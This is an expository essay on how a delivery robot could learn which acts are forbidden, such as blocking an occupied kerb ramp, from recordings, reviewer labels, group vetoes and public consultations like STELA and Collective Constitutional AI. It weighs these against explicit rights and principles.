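The company has 1,000 recordings, and in 20 of them somebody is waiting at the ramp. The simplest fix is to give these 20 more weight. If each counts as much as 49 ordinary deliveries, they make up half the data, and the gain from the give-way rule rises from 0.032 to 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.80, which is eight times the stopping threshold. A weight of a little over three would be enough to pass the threshold, but the larger weight also lets the algorithm learn rules for encounters where the temptation is weaker.

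Weighting also magnifies the effect of coincidences. When encounters are weighted to make up half the data, the algorithm will ban any act that the model predicts in more than about 18% of encounters but that no courier did. A harmless act just above that level has about a 2% chance of being absent from 20 encounters by luck, and a 37% chance of being absent from five. Weighting makes good use of the encounters the company has, but the company may still need to record more.

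Reweighting does nothing about breaches. If the couriers block the ramp in 10% of encounters, there is an 88% chance that the 20 recordings include at least one breach, which makes the algorithm discard the rule whatever the weights are. Someone has to identify the breaches. Suppose that wheelchair users mark the recordings in which the courier blocked the ramp, and the company removes them. If there are two, the remaining 18 all follow the rule. After reweighting, the gain is again 0.80 and the algorithm adds the rule.

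The wheelchair users supply knowledge that the company lacked, but a hard constraint requires them to find every breach. The table shows the chance that no breach remains if couriers block the ramp in 10% of encounters.

| Share of breaches that the reviewers find | 20 encounters | 200 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Ranking the deliveries is less sensitive to missed breaches. Suppose the reviewers put one blocked ramp in the bad group but miss another, leaving it in the good group with the 18 considerate deliveries. The 18 comparisons between a clear ramp and the blocked one all favour a larger penalty for blocking. The remaining comparison is between two blocked ramps, so the penalty applies equally to both and can't change their order. The missed breach would reduce the penalty only if the bad group also contained considerate deliveries that the reviewers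 disliked for another reason, such as a broken parcel.

If couriers ignore the wheelchair user and block the ramp in 16 of 20 encounters, labels can still identify blocking as prohibited, which recordings alone cannot do. But removing the 16 breaches leaves the company with only four encounters. A harmless act that couriers perform in 18% of encounters would have a 45% chance of being absent from those four by luck, so the company should stage more encounters with couriers who know the rule.

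If the state doesn't include who is waiting, the labels can at least reveal that omission. If reviewers object to some stops on the ramp and accept others that look identical in the data, the data must be missing something that matters to them. An engineer can then compare recordings of the accepted stops and the rejected ones to see what it is.

Stop signals could make up for encounters missing from the recordings, but only after the company deploys the robot, and each signal would come from someone whose ramp the robot had already blocked.

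### Combining objections from several groups

The repair relied on what wheelchair users said. In practice, blind pedestrians, parents with prams, cyclists and shopkeepers will also have objections, and some of these will be mistaken. Suppose the company recruits five people from each of eight groups, and each person wrongly objects to 5% of harmless acts, independently of the others. Another act seriously harms only wheelchair users. Each wheelchair user has a 90% chance of objecting to it, and everyone else has a 5% chance, the same as for a harmless act.

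| How the company combines objections | Chance of forbidding the harmful act | Share of harmless acts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 40 people | practically none | practically none |
| Majority of the five people in any one group | 99% | 1% |
| Veto for one representative of each group | 93% | 34% |
| Veto for each of the 40 people | over 99.9% | 87% |

The first row is a form of averaging. The wheelchair users contribute at most five objections out of 40, so they cannot reach a majority on their own. Lowering the required share would help, but with eight equal groups, a unanimous group could prevail alone only if that share were below 12.5%. If the company weighted each group by its share of the population, the required share would have to be below 2%.

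A separate threshold for each group does much better here. The groups no longer dilute one another's objections, and requiring a majority within each group filters out individual mistakes. The low error rate depends on those mistakes being independent. If all five members of a group misunderstand the question in the same way, the group is wrong as often as one person, and the share of harmless acts forbidden rises towards the figure in the third row.

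The result also depends on how the company defines the groups. Suppose it recruits five disabled people instead of five wheelchair users, and only one in five of the people it draws from needs the ramp. If only those who need the ramp object, the chance that most of the panel objects falls from 99% to 6%. The raters' scores in *DisaBench* suggest this is a realistic danger. If one objection out of five were enough, the chance of catching the problem would rise to 67%, but the panel would also wrongly object to 23% of harmless acts.

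A veto means that an objection from one group's representative is enough to forbid an act, whatever everybody else thinks. The table's figure of 34% of harmless acts forbidden assumes that each of the eight representatives wrongly objects to 5% of harmless acts, and that their mistakes are independent. A harmless act then escapes all eight vetoes with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 8, or 66%. If the representatives all made the same mistakes, the vetoes would forbid only 5% of harmless acts, and if their mistakes never overlapped, 40%. The share forbidden also grows with the number of groups, and would reach 64% with 20 groups and independent mistakes.

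This could leave the robot with nowhere to stop. Suppose each address has three harmless places to stop, and the vetoes rule out each one independently with a probability of 34%. The robot would then have no permitted place to stop at about 4% of addresses, which is twice as often as couriers meet somebody waiting at the ramp.

A second review would greatly reduce this problem. If the representatives reconsider each objection and withdraw four out of five mistaken ones, each wrongly objects to only 1% of harmless acts. The eight vetoes together then forbid about 8% of harmless acts, and at roughly one address in 2,000 the robot has nowhere to stop. The wheelchair user stays protected only if her representative resists pressure to withdraw justified objections too.

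## Consultation studies and the dispute over who decides what is forbidden

Before a group veto can work, somebody has to decide which groups get a representative and what an objection can override. At present, developers usually decide. *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic chose three criteria for judging a chatbot's answers: helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers explained in 2021 that the words were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what they wanted from such a system. OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted the list with small changes. The article notes that this justification is circular, because the only evidence that the developers chose well is their own wishes.

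Two teams have instead asked outsiders for their views and turned those views into rules. Both studies concern chatbots rather than robots, and neither uses recordings of behaviour. They are still relevant to the kerb ramp case because each team's method determined whose views ended up in the rules.

### Focus groups in four communities

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked 44 people in the United States how a chatbot should behave. They held two online focus groups with each of four communities: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They chose these communities because of their history of marginalisation, and partly because they could recruit participants from them.

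Experts on online abuse first listed the kinds of hostile speech each community faces. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another on these themes and picked conversations in which it was debatable whether the reply was acceptable. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot first says the user probably qualifies, but after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it says the user no longer counts as underprivileged. Participants rated six to nine such conversations, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. One objected that the chatbot might discourage somebody whose decision to study at all depends on the cost.

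Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, including any that only one of them had noted, so one participant's comment could be enough to add a rule. Four outside experts then checked the wording against what participants had said. The table compares these rules with those that developers wrote for three chatbots. It shows the percentage of each set that falls into each category, and some rules count in more than one.

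| Category | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 31 | 38 | 73 | 11 |
| Impartiality | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 17 | 7 | 19 |
| Humility | 5 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Respect for rights | 11 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

Participants put much more weight on impartiality than the developers did. Many objected to a chatbot that favoured one group or treated one culture as the norm. They also wanted it to admit uncertainty and not to guess who the user was.

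None of the 38 rules counts as a rule about rights, which is surprising because marginalised people have particular reason to want such rules. This is partly because the researchers filed a rule against prejudice on grounds of race or religion under impartiality, although their definition of rights includes freedom from discrimination. The conversations also concerned hostile speech, so participants had little occasion to bring up privacy or health care. A consultation, like a set of recordings, can miss a protection because the situation that calls for it never comes up.

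### A constitution from a thousand people

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) consulted the public on a larger scale in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The project builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which people write a list of principles, the constitution, and an AI model uses it to pick the better of two answers. The chatbot then learns to give answers like the preferred ones.

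The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful" and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet.

To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis, the voting platform, groups participants who tend to vote alike, and here it found two groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that agrees. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This meant a minimum score of 0.723. After merging similar statements,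 they had 75 principles.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. One that did not was a principle that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities and understanding of them, which the researchers merged from three statements. Anthropic's constitution opposed discrimination in general but had no principle on accessibility. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles was less biased on all nine kinds of social bias tested, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics.

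So a sample of mostly non-disabled people can agree on a protection for disabled people that a company's experts had left out. But these participants gave up nothing by agreeing, just as raters give up nothing by labeling. It is also unclear how much the principle itself changed the model. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the models obeyed their constitutions, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

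The consultation did not bind Anthropic either. The instructions told participants that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. Shortly after Anthropic published the results in October 2023, the New York Times reported that Claude still used the constitution Anthropic had written.

### Did the majority overrule the minority?

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern the model even for people who reject them. He cites the two groups' strong disagreement over whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good above individual rights, and writes that the majority won on such divisive statements.

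That may describe the vote count, but it does not describe how Huang and colleagues chose the principles. They left both the statement about the common good and its opposite, which put individual liberty first, out of the public's constitution because the groups did not agree on either. Since neither group's share can exceed 100%, a statement needs the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group to reach the minimum score. The table gives invented examples for groups in the proportion of 708 to 386. These are the sizes the researchers list, but they add up to more than the 1,002 participants, so they can only be a rough guide.

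| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 82% | 0.50 | No |
| 76% | 98% | 84% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 60% | 100% | 74% | 0.60 | No |

The first two statements have almost the same support overall, and a simple majority vote would adopt all three. The score keeps the larger group from imposing a rule that half the smaller group does not support, which answers Caputo's charge as he states it.

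The third statement points to a different problem. Everyone in the smaller group wants this rule, but it fails because 40% of the larger group does not support it. The method gives each group something close to a veto over new rules. If the rule is a prohibition, and anything not forbidden is allowed, the group that blocks it gets its way. A minority that needs protection is therefore at a disadvantage when other groups can veto new prohibitions, and it would need a veto over permissions to protect itself.

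The groups also consist of people who vote alike across many topics, not people who suffer the same harm. Suppose that 2% of each group use wheelchairs, and that participants vote on a statement allowing robots to stop briefly on occupied ramps. If every wheelchair user disagrees and 90% of everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.78 and passes. A sample of this size would include about 20 wheelchair users. Participants voted on an average of 34 of the 275 statements, so if the votes were spread evenly, only two or three wheelchair users would vote on this one.

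Caputo's other complaint, that people have to live under principles they voted against, applies to any single set of rules. He suggests that people might set the values of the AI systems they use. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a related design, in which small models representing particular communities are attached to a general model, and developers can add more without retraining the general model. Both ideas suit a chatbot whose user bears the consequences of its answers. At the ramp, the delivery company uses the robot but the wheelchair user bears the consequences, so the wrong party would choose the settings.

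### From what people do to what they ought to do

Consultations collect opinions and inverse constraint learning uses observed behaviour. According to a long-standing argument, neither can establish by itself what is forbidden. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate this with the obviously bad inference that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. They call it the naturalistic fallacy to draw a conclusion about what is right from a premise that only describes people.

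*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also considers closing the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. This makes the inference valid, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject the premise because people regularly behave badly. In the courier example, the premise would mean that the robot ought to block the ramp as often as the couriers do.

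Engineers could instead have machines learn only from people who behave well. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". The wheelchair turned out well because its designers had suitable pedestrians for it to learn from. The designers made the ethical judgment when they chose those pedestrians, so they should state and defend the principle behind their choice instead of presenting the result as something the machine observed.

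Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, make a similar case with a simulated shop. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer, so buying it brings a gain of 30. A thief who is caught loses 100, so stealing brings 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, which is more than 30 whenever that chance is below 30%. Under those conditions, a program that learns to maximise this reward will steal, and a second program that learns from the first will learn that stealing is the right action.

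They also object that even a program that observes only good behaviour learns what people did without learning why, so it has little guidance in situations that nobody demonstrated. Norms are useful partly because they spare us from having to try forbidden acts. Some norms also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot should let a wheelchair user go first if she reached the ramp before it, and may go first otherwise. Once both are at the ramp, the scene looks the same in either case, so a program that considers only the present scene will get one of the cases wrong. In the example that Arnold and colleagues analyse, such a program breaks the norms half the time. A constraint on states and actions has the same weakness unless the state records who arrived first.

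### What a list of rules leaves out

Supporters of learning from behaviour can claim that common behaviour is evidence of protections nobody would think to write down, without claiming that it is right. Arnold and colleagues report Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's view that explicit rules are too rigid to apply across many settings, and agree that programming all of morality by hand is unworkable.

Legal theory offers some support. Caputo draws on the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that lawmakers can't foresee every situation or decide in advance what they would want in each. Most rules therefore have a core of clear cases and a vague edge. "Do not block an occupied ramp" clearly covers a wheelchair user who is waiting to cross. It is less clear whether the rule covers a user ten metres away, one who has stopped beside the ramp to talk to a friend, or a robot that pauses there for five seconds.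 Considerate couriers settle such cases every day without stating a rule.

A list of rules probably could not entirely replace the couriers' example, but their behavior can only suggest that something is forbidden, not show that it is allowed. A courier who gives way provides a reason to look for a rule. Blocking the ramp shows only that a courier was willing to do so, although Scobee and Sastry's algorithm treats such an act as showing that no rule forbids it.

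Caputo describes a way to find unwritten rules by asking people about cases. A team at the University of Washington collects real questions, many of them legal, and asks experts which facts would change the right answer, such as the age of the people involved. A language model then writes variations of each case that differ in those facts, and members of the public judge an AI system's responses to them. People can often agree on a case even when they disagree about the principle behind it. The team had not yet trained a model on such cases when Caputo wrote. For the ramp, a company could vary how far away the wheelchair user is and how long the stop lasts, and ask wheelchair users to judge each version, though it would already need to know about the ramp to write the first case.

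### Rights outside the learning

In many countries, a constitutional court can strike down a law that violates a right, even if a large majority voted for it. The equivalent for a robot is a rule that its engineers keep separate from what it learns, so that neither recorded demonstrations nor votes can weaken it.

Arnold and colleagues propose something close to this. They write norms in formal logic, and the program maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, a program on a small grid can reach either of two goals, and a norm forbids the nearer one. The program learns to go to the other, even if the forbidden goal has the higher reward. For this to work, the norm must take priority over the reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz later let demonstrations set the weights of the norms on their list, and their program learned to break one of them.

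Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that such rules limit only part of what the machine learns. If it still learns ethical norms from observation within those limits, it commits the same fallacy. They would use principles to state the conditions an action must meet, and observation only to check whether it meets them. Under one of their principles, respect for autonomy, nobody should adopt a plan that they must believe to be incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

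A robot that stops in front of the wheelchair user at the ramp prevents her from crossing the street as she planned. The principle forbids the stop whether she is there in 2% of deliveries or 50%, and regardless of what most couriers do. Observation still has a role, because somebody has to find out that she has no other way onto the pavement.

*Positive Alignment* presents another alternative to adding up preferences, which is to hold an AI system to the standards that suit its social role. For the delivery robot, these might be the standards of a conscientious courier. People's preferences would then be evidence about the standards but would not settle them. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves open who defines the role. The company, its customers and the people on the pavement would probably describe it differently.

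The people who write a list of rights can also leave something out. Anthropic's constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but had no specific principle on accessibility until members of the public supplied one. The STELA participants did not mention the rights to privacy and education, which Anthropic had included. An explicit list is therefore better if several kinds of people contribute to it, even if none of them can later vote to remove a right.

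The wording of a principle matters as well. Caputo reports an experiment in which a model trained on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity behaved well overall, while specific principles gave more control over particular behaviour. If the robot is told only to "respect disabled people", it might still block the ramp. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a significant gap between abstract principles and requirements that engineers can verify. They propose a process in which developers determine the requirements, validate them, build them in and then check that the system meets them. A verifiable requirement for the robot might be that it never stops on a ramp while somebody is waiting within five metres, and leaves within ten seconds if somebody arrives.

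### Dissent within a group, and demands on others

Members of a minority often disagree with one another. In STELA, some women criticised a chatbot's answer about the wage gap because it left out women who cannot or do not want to have children. Similarly, most wheelchair users might want robots to keep off occupied ramps entirely, while some might accept a short stop because they depend on deliveries themselves. Recordings of couriers would contain neither opinion. If one representative holds a veto for the group, the dissenters are still outvoted, though by a smaller group than before.

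An individual right deals with this better because its holder can waive it. The robot keeps off the ramp unless the person waiting signals it to go ahead, and the autonomy principle allows for this kind of consent. This doesn't resolve every disagreement. If some wheelchair users want robots kept off empty ramps too, so that they never have to ask, no individual can waive that rule without affecting the others.

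It is harder to decide what to forbid when a group wants to restrict other people. Suppose the residents of a street demand that the robot never stop outside a hostel for homeless people. This demand has the same form as the wheelchair user's, since both name a place where the robot must not stop. A system of vetoes would grant both. A vote could also grant the residents' demand, because there are few people in the hostel. Recordings might even support it, if couriers already avoid the hostel.

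The autonomy principle treats the two demands differently. Keeping the robot away from the hostel interferes with people who are doing nothing wrong by ordering a parcel, but keeping it off an occupied ramp interferes only with a plan to obstruct somebody, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker don't count interference with an unethical plan as a violation. The test is less decisive when both sides have ethical plans that interfere with each other. For example, a blind pedestrian may want the robot to beep constantly so that she can hear it coming, while people who live along its route want to sleep.

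Supporters of vetoes could limit them to acts that harm the group holding the veto. But the residents would say that stops outside the hostel harm them, so somebody would have to judge, as a court does, whether the harm is real and serious enough. The holder of an unlimited veto can use it to bargain over unrelated matters. Other groups also have a reason to demand vetoes, and even eight could rule out about a third of harmless acts.

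### Groups that are asked too often or never

Each STELA participant spent about two hours on the study, including preparation, and received 150 dollars, which is fair for a single study. But if 100 wheelchair users in a city were willing to take part in consultations, and 20 companies each invited ten of them four times a year, each person would attend eight sessions a year. If 5,000 people without disabilities shared the same number of places, each would attend about once in six years. The smaller the group, the more work falls on each member. Bergman and colleagues also warn that consultation can be extractive when it mainly benefits the developer.

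Learning from recordings avoids this burden only because it consults nobody. Explicit rights reduce it, because wheelchair users can help write one rule that binds all 20 companies. Shared tests could help too. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which builds on STELA, community members and health experts together worked out the categories and judgments for evaluating health chatbots. A company can run such a test on each new version of its software without consulting the same people again, although someone has to update the test when the robots start doing something new.

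Some groups are too small or too scattered to consult in this way. A random sample of 1,002 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. Recruitment criteria also exclude people. STELA required fluent English, and Huang and colleagues invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because other participants in their pilots gave useless answers more often. The company that supplied their participants did not record race, so they could not check whether they had reached enough people of each race.

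A group of this kind doesn't need to be representative to point out a missing rule. One person's account of being stranded is enough for the company to investigate, and others can then judge whether the rule is justified. But this works only if that person knows whom to tell and expects an answer.

The reasoned principles are strongest here because they can protect people whom nobody has identified. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker mention an extended version of the autonomy principle for acts that are certain to interfere with someone's plans, but not with any particular person's, such as throwing a bomb into a crowd. Leaving a robot on a kerb ramp overnight is a milder case if someone is practically certain to need the ramp before morning. The engineers need to know what the ramp is for, but not who will need it.
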